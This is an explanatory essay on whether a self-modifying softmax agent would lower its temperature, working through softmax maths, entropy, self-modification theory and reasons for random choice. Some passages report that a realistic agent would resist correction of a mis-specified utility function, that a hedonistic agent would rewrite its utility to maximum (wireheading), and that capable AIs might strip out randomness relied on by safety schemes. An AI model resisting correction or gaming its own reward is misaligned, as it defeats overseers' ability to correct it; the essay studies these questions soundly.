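# Whether a self-modifying softmax agent would choose to lower its own temperature

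## Softmax choice, temperature and self-modification

A softmax agent chooses at random among its options, with odds that favour the better ones. A number called the temperature sets how strongly the odds favour them. At a low temperature the agent takes its best option almost every time, and at a very high one it chooses among all its options with nearly equal probability. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that softmax is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers in that field also use it to model how people behave.

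The softmax rule came from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1868 to describe the states of a system, which is why its parameter is called temperature. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce later derived it as a rule of choice, and John Bridle coined the name "softmax" in 1989. Economists call it the logit model.

Suppose the agent can rewrite its own program, including its temperature. Whether it would lower the temperature until it always took the best option depends on why it chooses randomly in the first place. Some softmax agents would, since a random choice is sometimes a worse choice, but others would not.

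### The rule and an example

Each option a has a utility u(a), a number for how good the agent expects the option to be. The agent chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Σ exp(u(b)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over every option b. The exponential gives each option a positive weight, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

Suppose a softmax agent chooses among three options, A, B and C, with utilities 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their weights are e³ ≈ 20.09, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 28.47. The agent picks A with probability 0.705, B with 0.260 and C with 0.035 (rounded so that they sum to 1). Its expected utility is 0.705 × 3 + 0.260 × 2 + 0.035 × 0 = 2.635. An argmax agent, or maximizer, always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it takes A and gets 3. The softmax agent's randomness therefore loses it 0.365 in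 expected utility per choice. Halving the temperature raises its expected utility to 2.875, which recovers about two thirds of the loss.

| Temperature | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected utility | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 2.875 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 2.635 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 2.303 | 0.953 |
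| 10 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 1.818 | 1.091 |
| growing without limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.099 |

Both limits follow from the formula. As T grows, every u(a)/T shrinks towards 0, every weight approaches 1, and the options become equally likely. As T falls towards 0, the gaps between the exponents grow. B is exp(−1/T) times as likely as A, which is 0.37 at T = 1 but only 0.00005 at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature is called cooling, and complete cooling turns the agent into a maximizer. Its choice stays random only when options tie for best. If B were also worth 3, the completely cooled agent would be equally likely to choose A or B, without losing any utility. Bierlaire works out the general case in *Derivation of the logit model*.

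The odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. The ratio of P(A) to P(B) is exp((3 − 2)/T), and adding 100 to every utility would not change it. At a temperature of 1, an option worth two less than another is chosen about 14% as often, according to the textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, and C is worth two less than B. The ratio of A to B also doesn't depend on whether C is available. Decision theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it very nearly forces the softmax formula. Pitis shows this by assuming that there are at least three options, that better options get higher probability, and that the odds between any two depend only on the gap in their utilities. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so the factor for a gap of 1 times the factor for a gap of 2 must equal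 the factor for a gap of 3. In the example, at a temperature of 1, that is 2.72 × 7.39 = 20.09. Only an exponential function rises with the gap and has factors that multiply whenever gaps are added.

The same property means that adding or removing worse options changes the agent's expected utility. Removing C raises it from 2.635 to 2.731, because the agent can no longer choose C by mistake. Restoring C and adding a second copy of B lowers P(A) from 0.705 to 0.560 and expected utility to 2.504. Neither change would affect a maximizer. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. Softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. So an agent that cared only about expected utility would have reason to remove its worse options, and lowering its temperature has much the same effect on all of them at once.

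### Measuring the randomness

Two quantities from information theory help in comparing one degree of randomness with another. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An agent certain to pick A has an entropy of 0. An agent equally likely to pick any of three options has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the maximum for three options. At T = 1 the three terms of the sum are 0.246 for A, 0.350 for B and 0.118 for C, which add up to 0.714 nats. C contributes about a sixth of this total, although the agent picks it only 3.5% of the time.

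KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution, p, departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

KL(p‖q) is 0 when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If q is the even lottery over A, B and C, the divergence is 0.385 nats for the agent at T = 1, 0.719 at T = 0.5 and 1.099 for the maximizer. Each figure equals ln 3 minus the agent's entropy, so divergence from an even lottery carries the same information as entropy. This no longer holds when q is another habitual policy, such as one that already leans towards B. The order of p and q also matters. KL(p‖q) is 0.094 when p is the T = 0.5 agent and q is the T = 1 agent, and 0.145 when they are swapped.

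### A temperature needs a utility scale

Multiplying the utilities by a constant has the same effect on choice as dividing the temperature by it, because the formula contains only the quotient u/T. Multiplying all three utilities by 10, to 30, 20 and 0, while leaving the temperature at 1 makes the agent pick A all but about once in 22,000 times, exactly as the original agent would at T = 0.1. Raising the temperature to 10 as well restores the original choice probabilities.

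Utilities have no natural unit, so someone who watches the agent choose can work out only the quotient of utility and temperature, not either one separately. Bierlaire makes this point about the logit model, and notes that economists who fit it to data usually set the scale to 1. Pitis calls any claim about the "right" temperature vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. For the agent with options A, B and C, the utilities therefore stay at 3, 2 and 0, and every temperature refers to that scale.

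Locking the temperature would not by itself stop an agent from making its choices less random. If the agent could still edit its utilities, it could multiply them by 10, which would have the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10.

### Changing oneself

An agent modifies itself when one of its actions changes how it will choose later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal treatment. In its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is the complete rule for choosing an action given the agent's history so far. Editing source code counts as self-modification, and so does a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, because both change the policy. In a second version, the agent can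 replace its utility function instead, which changes its behaviour by changing its goals.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A program that updates its estimates as it goes still follows one rule from history to action, even though its behavior changes over time. Designers also commonly set the temperature to fall as learning proceeds. An agent following such a schedule lowers its temperature without modifying itself, though it would be modifying itself if it discarded the schedule.

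An agent that can modify itself may tolerate a trait without choosing to keep it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* illustrates this with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer, since it expects a maximizer's results to clear the threshold too. An agent that wants only paperclips, by contrast, will build only successors that want paperclips. Wanting only paperclips is therefore reflectively stable, meaning that an agent with this trait would choose to keep it if free to modify itself.

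A self-modifying agent will usually keep its goals. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he would kill people after taking it, and he now thinks that would be terrible. Incompetence, by contrast, gets in the way of whatever an agent is after. A self-improving AI that loses to humans at poker, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, can therefore be expected to fix the fault without any special prompting. A softmax agent's temperature might be a fault of this kind, or it might be part of what the agent cares about.

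### What a rational agent would do to itself

Everitt and colleagues asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could modify itself without limit. They found that the answer depends on whether the agent foresees that its modified self will make the later decisions, and on whether it scores those decisions by its current utility function or its future one.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it foresees how modifying itself would change its behavior and judges the result by its current utility function. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. If a replacement policy would act worse than the present one in some situation that could come up next, the agent foresees this and scores the replacement strictly lower, so it does not choose it. The same reasoning applies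 at each later step. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown a weaker result, that an agent which modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, so it may rewrite itself, for example into a faster program that does the same things, but never into one that does worse by its original utility function.

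An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will then have is what Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic. The paper's example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug allows it to submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the program is hedonistic, submitting this command is its best option, and afterwards it has no reason to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this switch at every opportunity is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal was.

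The softmax agent could harm itself in the same way by rewriting its utilities so that A, B and C are all worth 3. It would then have no reason to favour A, so at any temperature it would pick evenly among the three. Its average would rise from 2.635 to 3 by the new utilities but fall to 1.667 by the old ones, the same as at infinite temperature. The realistic agent foresees this and declines to make the change, much as Gandhi declines the pill.

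An agent can also fail if it judges by its current utilities but assumes that its current policy will keep making its decisions however it modifies itself. Such an agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may ruin its policy by accident.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* describes a less capable agent, which might want to preserve its preferences but lack the skill. "Harmless" in the theorem means harmless by the agent's own original utility function, so if its designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected.

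For the temperature, the most important condition of the theorem is that the agent starts out optimal. The agent with T = 1 does not if it cares only about the utilities of 3, 2 and 0, because it averages 2.635 when it could get 3. The theorem is about preserving the goal, and it doesn't imply that an agent will keep a way of choosing that serves the goal badly. Everitt and colleagues warn of a version of this problem in agents that explore. Designers often make a learning agent act at random some of the time so that it explores and doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. This exploration typically lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

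So a clear-sighted agent will judge a lower temperature by what it cares about now. Its decision depends on whether the values 3, 2 and 0 are correct and capture everything it cares about.

### Four reasons to be random

There are four main accounts of why an agent might choose by softmax. The randomness may be error, with the agent trying to take the best option but noise sometimes making it take another. The agent may value the randomness, and willingly give up a little utility to keep its choices varied. It may be hedging, spreading its choices because it doubts its own utilities. Or it may be saving effort, because the extra utility from finding and taking the best option every time isn't worth the work.

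The agent's choices need not reveal which account is true. An agent follows softmax if a new random term, drawn from a bell-like curve called the type 1 extreme value distribution, is added to each utility at every choice and the agent takes the option with the highest total. An agent that instead faces a penalty for acquiring information about its options, based on Shannon's entropy, also follows softmax, possibly with extra weight on options it tends to choose anyway. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, every random-term model has an information penalty that yields the same choice probabilities, and that the reverse holds for the family of penalties they study. The other two accounts overlap in a similar way. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed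 Utility*, study agents that maximize expected utility plus a term that can reward spreading their choices, and show that this corresponds to a form of aversion to ambiguity, the dislike of betting on unknown odds. An observer who logged a million choices and found A, B and C in the proportions 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 could not tell which of the four agents had made them.

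## If the randomness is error, the agent would lower its temperature

If the randomness is error, the agent cares only about the utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and the softmax formula describes how often it chooses a worse action by mistake. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a paper on inferring an agent's beliefs from how it forages, treats softmax this way, describing it as adding a "sub-optimality" because the agent now has some chance of choosing a worse action.

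An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself, because lowering its temperature raises its expected utility. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.239 per choice, and lowering it to 0 adds 0.365. The agent makes the change once and benefits at every later choice, so lowering the temperature to 0 adds 365 over a thousand choices.

### Why cooling helps in a single choice

The example isn't a lucky case. Cooling raises expected utility for any set of options, unless they are all equally good. The proof is easier to follow in terms of precision, β = 1/T, which rises as the agent cools. Write Z for the sum of the weights, Σ exp(βu(b)). The agent's expected utility is then

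E[u] = Σ u(a) exp(βu(a)) / Z

Now differentiate with respect to β, using the quotient rule. The derivative of the numerator is Σ u(a)² exp(βu(a)), and dividing this by Z gives E[u²]. The derivative of Z is Σ u(a) exp(βu(a)), which equals Z times E[u], so the second term of the quotient rule comes to (E[u])². Therefore

dE[u]/dβ = E[u²] − (E[u])² = Var(u)

The right-hand side is the variance of the utilities under the agent's current choice probabilities. A variance is never negative, and because a softmax agent might take any option, this one is zero only if all the options have the same utility. *Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning* (Ho, 2026) proves the same result for a wider class of policies and calls the ordinary version the usual variance identity for softmax.

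A small rise in precision shifts probability from options worse than the agent's average to options better than it. The shift gains more when the options differ more, and less once the agent rarely takes the bad ones. At T = 1 the variance is 7.386 − 6.944 = 0.442. If the variance stayed at 0.442, raising the precision from 1 to 2 would gain 0.442. But by T = 0.5 the agent takes A 88% of the time and the variance has fallen to 0.123, so the whole step gains only 0.239.

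Each further reduction in temperature helps the agent less. It loses 0.125 per choice at T = 0.5, 0.018 at T = 0.25 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. At low temperatures nearly all of the loss comes from choosing B by mistake, and it is roughly exp(−1/T). An agent that sets a continuous quantity, such as a price, must cool further to make its loss as small. A formula in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) implies that the loss around a single smooth peak is about T/2, so halving the temperature only halves the loss. In either case, an agent whose randomness is error will lower its temperature to zero if doing so has no drawback. If greater precision requires resources, the last gains may be too small to be worth them.

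### Sequences of decisions

Most agents make many choices, and each one can affect later options. Pitis proves a version of the result for such agents, showing that an agent's actual return, the discounted sum of the utilities it collects, never falls as its precision rises.

The proof is short. Call the return J, and let H be the total entropy of the agent's choices, discounted in the same way. Pitis's agent follows whichever policy maximizes J + TH. Take two temperatures, with T₁ lower than T₂, and compare the policies the agent would follow at each. The first policy is the best one at T₁, so

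J₁ + T₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + T₁H₂, which gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ T₁(H₂ − H₁)

The second is the best one at T₂, so

J₂ + T₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + T₂H₁, which gives J₁ − J₂ ≤ T₂(H₂ − H₁)

Together these mean that T₁(H₂ − H₁) is no greater than T₂(H₂ − H₁). Since T₂ is the larger temperature, H₂ − H₁ can't be negative, so the warmer policy is at least as random as the cooler one. It then follows from the first line that J₁ is at least as large as J₂. In the single choice among A, B and C, the entropy falls by 0.334 between T = 1 and T = 0.5, so the gain in J has to lie between 0.167 and 0.334, and it is 0.239.

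*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) describes the path between the two temperatures. As the precision rises, the agent's policy always moves in the direction that increases plain return fastest, under a particular way of measuring distance between policies. It follows from the paper's formulas that the return again grows at a rate proportional to a variance, here that of the action values in each state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The paper also proves that the loss from randomness shrinks exponentially as precision rises, whereas earlier bounds shrank only in proportion to the temperature.

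Pitis's agent, however, counts the entropy of its future choices as part of an action's value, so it will give up some return to reach a state where it has many options. An agent that regards its randomness as error has no reason to do that. It is more likely to rank its actions by what they would be worth if it made no later mistakes, and then sometimes pick the wrong one. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent that applies one temperature to values computed at another is not maximizing J + TH, and the proof depends on the agent doing so.

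Partly cooling such an agent can lower its average return. Suppose it first chooses between a sure 2 and a door, and behind the door are 401 options, one worth 3 and the rest worth nothing. The agent values the door at 3 because it assumes that it will then choose correctly. At T = 2 its average return is 0.78. Cooling to T = 1 lowers this to 0.64, because the agent now goes through the door 73% of the time instead of 62% and still nearly always picks a worthless option behind it. At T = 0.5 the return rises to 1.57, and with complete cooling it reaches 3, the best available, because the agent then does choose correctly behind the door. So in sequences of choices, the case for cooling a little is weaker than Pitis's result suggests, but the case for cooling completely still holds.

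### The general argument

This argument doesn't depend much on softmax. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, gives the general form in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*: under any utility function, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal. The mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of its options' utilities, so it falls below the maximum if any of them does. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, any mixture of the two is worth less than 3.

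Usually only one option is optimal, so an agent that sometimes takes another can do better by its own standards if it rewrites itself to stop. A smarter agent is more likely to notice this and to be able to make the change. Appel calls the result a "convergent pressure towards deterministic decision-making". If the argument held for every agent, it would defeat any safety scheme that relies on a capable AI choosing at random, since the AI would remove the randomness. Appel presents the argument in order to answer it, and most of the post describes agents that would choose to keep their randomness, but these agents score their options by something other than a single utility function, unlike an agent that cares only about 3, 2 and 0.

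Philosophers and statisticians reached the same conclusion without considering self-modification. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) calls it the Bayesian argument against randomization. Once an agent has probabilities for the possible states of the world, choosing randomly among actions never has higher expected utility than taking the best of them. Tossing a coin is permissible when two actions tie, and otherwise it's a mistake. Icard thinks the argument is valid but that its assumptions often fail.

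### When randomness is useful

The error account assumes that u captures everything the agent gets from an option. In the random-term model of softmax, the term added to each utility at each choice might be a misreading, or it might be a real passing taste, as when a diner feels like fish today. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, but the agent should lower its temperature only if the terms are misreadings. If they are real and average zero, the agent with options A, B and C gets an average of 3.349 per choice by following them, and only 3 if it always takes A. Its varied choices would then not be mistakes, and cooling until it always took A would lower its average by 0.349.

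Even an agent that cares only about u may find randomness useful for getting it. The most familiar case is exploration, as when a diner who sometimes orders at random finds a better dish. As Icard describes it, the Bayesian reply is that the diner could work out in advance which sequence of orders has the highest expected payoff, including the value of what they would learn from each meal, and that this sequence need not be random. This is a fair reply to the claim that exploration *requires* randomness, but such calculations are often far too long to carry out, so the diner may reasonably settle for a random rule.

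Softmax isn't a very good random rule for exploring, however. At T = 1 the agent picks C 3.5% of the time whether it has never tried C or has tried it a thousand times. It does the same on its last visit to the restaurant, when it can no longer use anything it learns.

An agent without memory is a stronger case. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) brought random policies into the search for good policies for agents that can't see the full state of the world and don't try to estimate it. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives a simple problem of this kind. In its smallest version, a prize is behind one of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, and the next prize appears behind a random door. Opening the wrong door gives a reward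 of −1, and the prize stays where it is. The agent can't see the prize and remembers nothing.

If the agent always opens the left-hand door, the prize eventually lands behind the right-hand door and stays there, and the agent loses 1 at every step after that. Always opening the right-hand door fails in the same way. If the agent tosses a coin at each step, it picks the correct door half the time and averages 0, which is the best a memoryless agent can do. This doesn't contradict Appel's proposition, which covers a single draw. An agent that tossed a coin once and then kept to that door would average −1, like the two fixed policies it was mixing. Tossing again at each step helps because it lets the agent switch doors without knowing that it is switching.

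An agent with one bit of memory no longer needs the coin. It can remember which door it opened last and alternate. It then always wins after a miss and wins half the time after a win, so it wins 2/3 of the time on average.

Icard's example is a driver who will meet 35 stop signs, each with a one in ten chance of a watching patrol and a fine of 20. Wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. A driver who can count should stop 32 times and skip 3, for an expected cost of 27.1. For a driver with no memory, the expected cost is 70 by always skipping and 28.1 by always stopping. Skipping each sign with a probability of 0.1 lowers it to about 27.4, which removes most of the gap between always stopping and the counting driver's plan.

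Even an otherwise ideal agent will keep some randomness of this kind, because every real agent has a finite memory. Icard describes an agent with only two mental states that must judge from a run of tosses whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Without randomness, its best plan is to guess 99% until it sees a tail and 90% forever after. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and barely better than chance after 500. If it instead returns to its first guess with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees a head, it is right at least 77% of the time, however long the run. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that for any random method there is a better one that isn't random and takes more thought. The two-state agent is a counterexample, because more thought can't make up for its lack of memory.

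The last case is an opponent who can predict the agent. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who knows how you choose, the only safe policy is to play each move a third of the time. The Bayesian argument doesn't apply because it assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, and here the state is the opponent's reply, which does. The argument does apply against an opponent who can't predict the agent. If they play rock even slightly too often, always playing paper is best.

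### Replacing the noise

Someone who holds the error view can accept all of these cases. In each one the agent randomizes because a random policy scores highest by u, so a maximizer whose options include random policies will choose it. But the maximizer has no use for softmax noise in everything it does. Pitis agrees that exploration, partial observation and robustness don't single out the softmax formula, let alone a particular temperature.

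The useful probabilities depend on the problem. In an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the best memoryless policy takes one of two actions with a probability of about 0.39. Softmax may not be able to produce the right probabilities at any temperature. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty always scores by shooting right if the goalkeeper dives left, but scores only half the time by shooting left if the goalkeeper dives right. The goalkeeper always saves the shot after diving to the correct side. Against a goalkeeper who knows how often the kicker shoots each way, the kicker should shoot left two thirds of the time, and will then score a third of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. If the goalkeeper also uses the best probabilities, the kicker's two sides are equally good. A softmax kicker who sees this will choose evenly between them at every temperature.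 The goalkeeper can then always dive right and hold the kicker to one goal in four.

Even when randomness is useful, an agent may need it only for some observations. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent loses nothing by choosing deterministically wherever its observation reveals the true state. Montúfar and colleagues also show that the number of ambiguous observations limits how much randomness a memoryless agent needs. An agent that can rewrite itself could keep choosing randomly when its observations are ambiguous and lower its temperature to zero everywhere else. It might also give itself more memory, which would help the agent at the two doors.

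The agent should be careful not to eliminate its randomness before it has a replacement for any benefit the randomness provides. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) describes a task in which any deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal at most half the time, while a policy that randomizes at the ambiguous point always reaches it, as long as each action has some chance of being chosen. A softmax agent would succeed at this task because of its randomness. If it treated that randomness as pure error and lowered its temperature to zero without a replacement, its success rate would fall from 100% to 50% or less.

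## If the agent values the randomness, it would keep its temperature

An agent may get something from its varied choices that the utilities of 3, 2 and 0 leave out. Its tastes may change from day to day, so that B is sometimes the better option. Or it may like variety for its own sake and give up a little utility to get it. Economists call the first model random utility and the second perturbed utility. Both lead to softmax choices, and in both the agent usually loses by choosing less randomly.

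### Passing tastes

In the random-utility model, the random term added to each option's utility is a taste that lasts for a single choice. The terms are independent draws from a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with a spread proportional to T. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) describes them as payoff shocks that the agent observes and an outside analyst doesn't. So the agent always chooses the option with the highest total utility, including the random term, and its choices look random only to someone who can't see its tastes.

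To find what the agent gains by following its tastes, suppose that each shock averages zero. The probability that a shock falls below x is then

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x/T − γ))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The highest total falls below x only if every option's total does. The shocks are independent, so the probability of this is the product of F(x − u(a)) over all the options:

exp(−exp(−x/T − γ) × Σ exp(u(a)/T))

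If m = T ln Σ exp(u(a)/T), the sum equals exp(m/T) and the expression becomes exp(−exp(−(x − m)/T − γ)), which is F(x − m). The highest total therefore has the same distribution as a single shock moved up by m, and it averages m. If the shocks averaged something other than zero, the same constant would be added to every option and nothing would change. For A, B and C at T = 1, m is ln 28.47, or 3.349.

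The choice probabilities come from the same calculation. At any level x, the chance that option a wins with a total of about x is proportional to exp(u(a)/T), with the same factor of proportionality for every option. Adding these chances over all levels gives the softmax formula. Because the factor is the same for every option, the winning total averages 3.349 whichever option wins. When the agent takes C, which looks like its worst mistake, C's shock averages 3.349 and fully makes up for its lower utility. The winning shock averages 1.349 for B and 0.349 for A. Weighted by how often the agent takes each option, the winning shocks average 0.714 per choice, which is exactly T times the entropy of its choices. The agent gives up an average of 0.365 in ordinary utility to get them, so it ends up 0.349 ahead of an agent that always takes A.

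If this agent rewrote itself to give its shocks half their proper weight, it would choose as a softmax agent does at T = 0.5 and average 3.255, a loss of 0.094. If it instead replaced its tastes with a random number generator set to its original odds, its average would fall much further, to 2.635, although nobody watching its choices could tell the difference. The agent therefore has reason to protect the connection between its tastes and its choices, but it gains nothing from randomness itself.

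If the shocks are misperceptions, the randomness is error and the agent should cool completely. If the tastes are real but exaggerated, an agent that discovers this would cool only part of the way. Suppose the agent feels its tastes at twice their true strength. At T = 1 it then gets an average of 2.635 plus half of 0.714, or 2.992, which is slightly less than it would get by always taking A. It does best by halving the weight it gives its tastes, which lowers its temperature to 0.5 and raises its average to 3.065.

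The agent would keep its temperature only if it also had a lasting aim to satisfy each new taste as it comes. A diner who feels like fish today doesn't usually want to eat fish for the rest of their life. But suppose the agent judged all its future choices by today's shocks. Those choices would average only 2.635 if its tastes kept changing, because they would be unrelated to today's shocks, and 3.349 if it froze its current tastes. So it would freeze them and always choose the option it preferred at that moment. There is about a 3.5% chance that this option would be C.

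### Variety for its own sake

A perturbed-utility agent has no hidden tastes. It chooses its probabilities directly, and it likes them to be spread out. In the form that Fudenberg and colleagues study, it picks the probabilities p that maximize

Σ [u(a)p(a) − c(p(a))]

where c is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. Because of the curve, putting a lot of probability on one option costs more than spreading it over several. If c(p) = T p ln p, the agent maximizes its expected utility plus T times its entropy, and it chooses by softmax. Other functions give other kinds of randomness. With c(p) = p², the agent would take A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and would never take C.

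Fudenberg and colleagues assume that every option has some chance of being chosen and that an observer has seen the agent choose from every menu (set of options) of two or three options. They show that the agent's choices then fit this model for some function c exactly when a single way of rescaling its probabilities makes the odds between any two options the same in every menu. Softmax probabilities have this property without rescaling.

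An agent that maximizes expected utility plus T times entropy loses by moving to any other probabilities, and there is an exact formula for how much. Let p be its softmax probabilities and Z the sum of the weights, Σ exp(u(a)/T). Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

u(a) = T ln Z + T ln p(a)

Now let the agent choose with some other probabilities q. Its score is

Σ q(a)u(a) − T Σ q(a) ln q(a)

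and putting in the expression for u(a) turns this into

T ln Z − T Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)) = T ln Z − T × KL(q‖p)

The agent scores T ln Z with its softmax probabilities p, and switching to q lowers its score by T times the KL divergence of q from p. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the agent does best with p.

For the agent with T = 1, the best score is again 3.349, made up of 2.635 in expected utility and 0.714 in entropy. Behaving as if its temperature were 0.5 would lose 0.094, always taking A would lose ln(1/0.705), or 0.349, and choosing evenly among the three would lose 0.584. The agent with passing tastes has the same losses, but it would miss the days when B or C suits it better, whereas this agent would miss the variety.

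This agent scores its mixture at 3.349, while no single option is worth more than 3. The argument that a random mixture can never beat its best option doesn't apply here because it requires a mixture to be worth the weighted average of its options.

Small changes in temperature hardly matter to such an agent. If it behaved as if its temperature were 0.9, it would gain 0.045 in expected utility and lose 0.048 in entropy, for a net loss of about 0.002. So it might well rewrite itself to choose slightly less randomly if doing so had even a small side benefit, such as making its program run faster. It would lower its temperature to zero only if the side benefit were at least 0.349 per choice.

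What the agent likes about variety also matters. If it wants each choice to be unpredictable, it needs a random draw every time. If it only wants its choices to be varied over the long run, it could follow a fixed timetable that takes A 705 times in every thousand, B 260 times and C 35 times. The timetable involves no randomness, but an agent that measures entropy by its long-run frequencies would also score it at 3.349. That agent would keep its frequencies but wouldn't object to replacing its random draws with the timetable.

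People sometimes randomize on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva offered subjects the same choice between lotteries several times in a row, after telling them it would repeat. A large majority didn't pick the same lottery every time, mostly when neither was clearly better, and 29% of the subjects paid to choose by coin flip. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that subjects also picked different options when choosing from two copies of the same menu at once. These results are good evidence that random choice isn't always an error, but weaker evidence of a taste for variety, because Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects typically said they didn't know which option was best, which sounds more like hedging.

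### Changing behaviour and changing the taste

For a perturbed-utility agent, T describes both how randomly it behaves and how strong its taste for variety is. An agent that can rewrite itself could change only its behaviour, or both its behaviour and its taste. The table shows how each change scores for an agent with T = 1, first by its current standard (expected utility plus 1 × entropy) and then by the standard it would have if its taste changed too.

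| New temperature | Score by the present standard | Score by the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.5 | 3.255 | 3.065 |
| 1 | 3.349 | 3.349 |
| 2 | 3.255 | 4.208 |
| 10 | 2.909 | 12.729 |

By the new standard, the score always rises with T, at a rate equal to the entropy H. This is because a small increase in T makes the agent give its existing randomness more weight. The agent also adjusts its probabilities slightly, but they were already the best ones for the old T, so the adjustment adds almost nothing. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the entropy rises from 0.714 to 0.953, and the score rises by 0.859.

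An agent that judged each change by the utility function it would have afterwards, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, would keep raising its temperature forever, and with it the value it places on randomness. At T = 10 it would score 12.729 by its new utility function but collect only 1.818 in ordinary utility. An agent that judges by its present utility function would reject the move to T = 10, because the change would lower its score from 3.349 to 2.909. It would reject a lower temperature for the same reason.

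Another agent, with T = 0.5, would also keep its temperature. By its own standard, it would do 0.072 worse if it behaved as if its temperature were 1. Each agent would refuse to adopt the other's temperature, and there is no neutral standard by which either is wrong. Every temperature is reflectively stable for agents of this kind.

Pitis describes one limit to this. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which has a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything later, and a risky one, which has a reward of -25 and doubles that weight. A maximizer always takes the safe action and gets 20 in total. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action. If it values its entropy and its temperature is above about 2.6, its total has no finite value, so it can't compare temperatures by their totals. Pitis rules this out by also assuming that the far future eventually stops mattering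 whatever the agent does.

An agent with passing tastes may be an exception in the other direction. Suppose its shocks are pleasures, and its lasting aim is to enjoy what it chooses. How much its tastes vary is then a fact about the agent, and its present utility function can assign a value to it. Doubling the spread of its tastes would make its good days better and its bad days worse, but its average enjoyment would rise from 3.349 to 4.208 because it always takes whichever option it currently likes best. Similarly, a diner has reason to cultivate stronger likes and dislikes, as long as they can go on ordering whatever they are in the mood for. This agent would therefore raise its temperature rather than lower it or leave it unchanged.

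### Whether an agent should value choosing

It's unclear whether a rational agent could value randomness, because expected utility theory seems to rule it out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery with softmax odds over A, B and C would then be worth 2.635, not 3.349.

Pitis tries to reconcile the two by separating chance from choice. Independence applies to chance, meaning lotteries that the environment imposes on an agent with a fixed plan. Different axioms apply when the agent selects among its options. Two of them are the conditions on choice probabilities that imply the softmax formula. Two more concern what a menu is worth to the agent. The first is that improving an option must never make the menu worth less. The second, which Pitis calls Value IIA (for independence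 of irrelevant alternatives), is that the probability of choosing an option must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Much of the proof relies on Value IIA.

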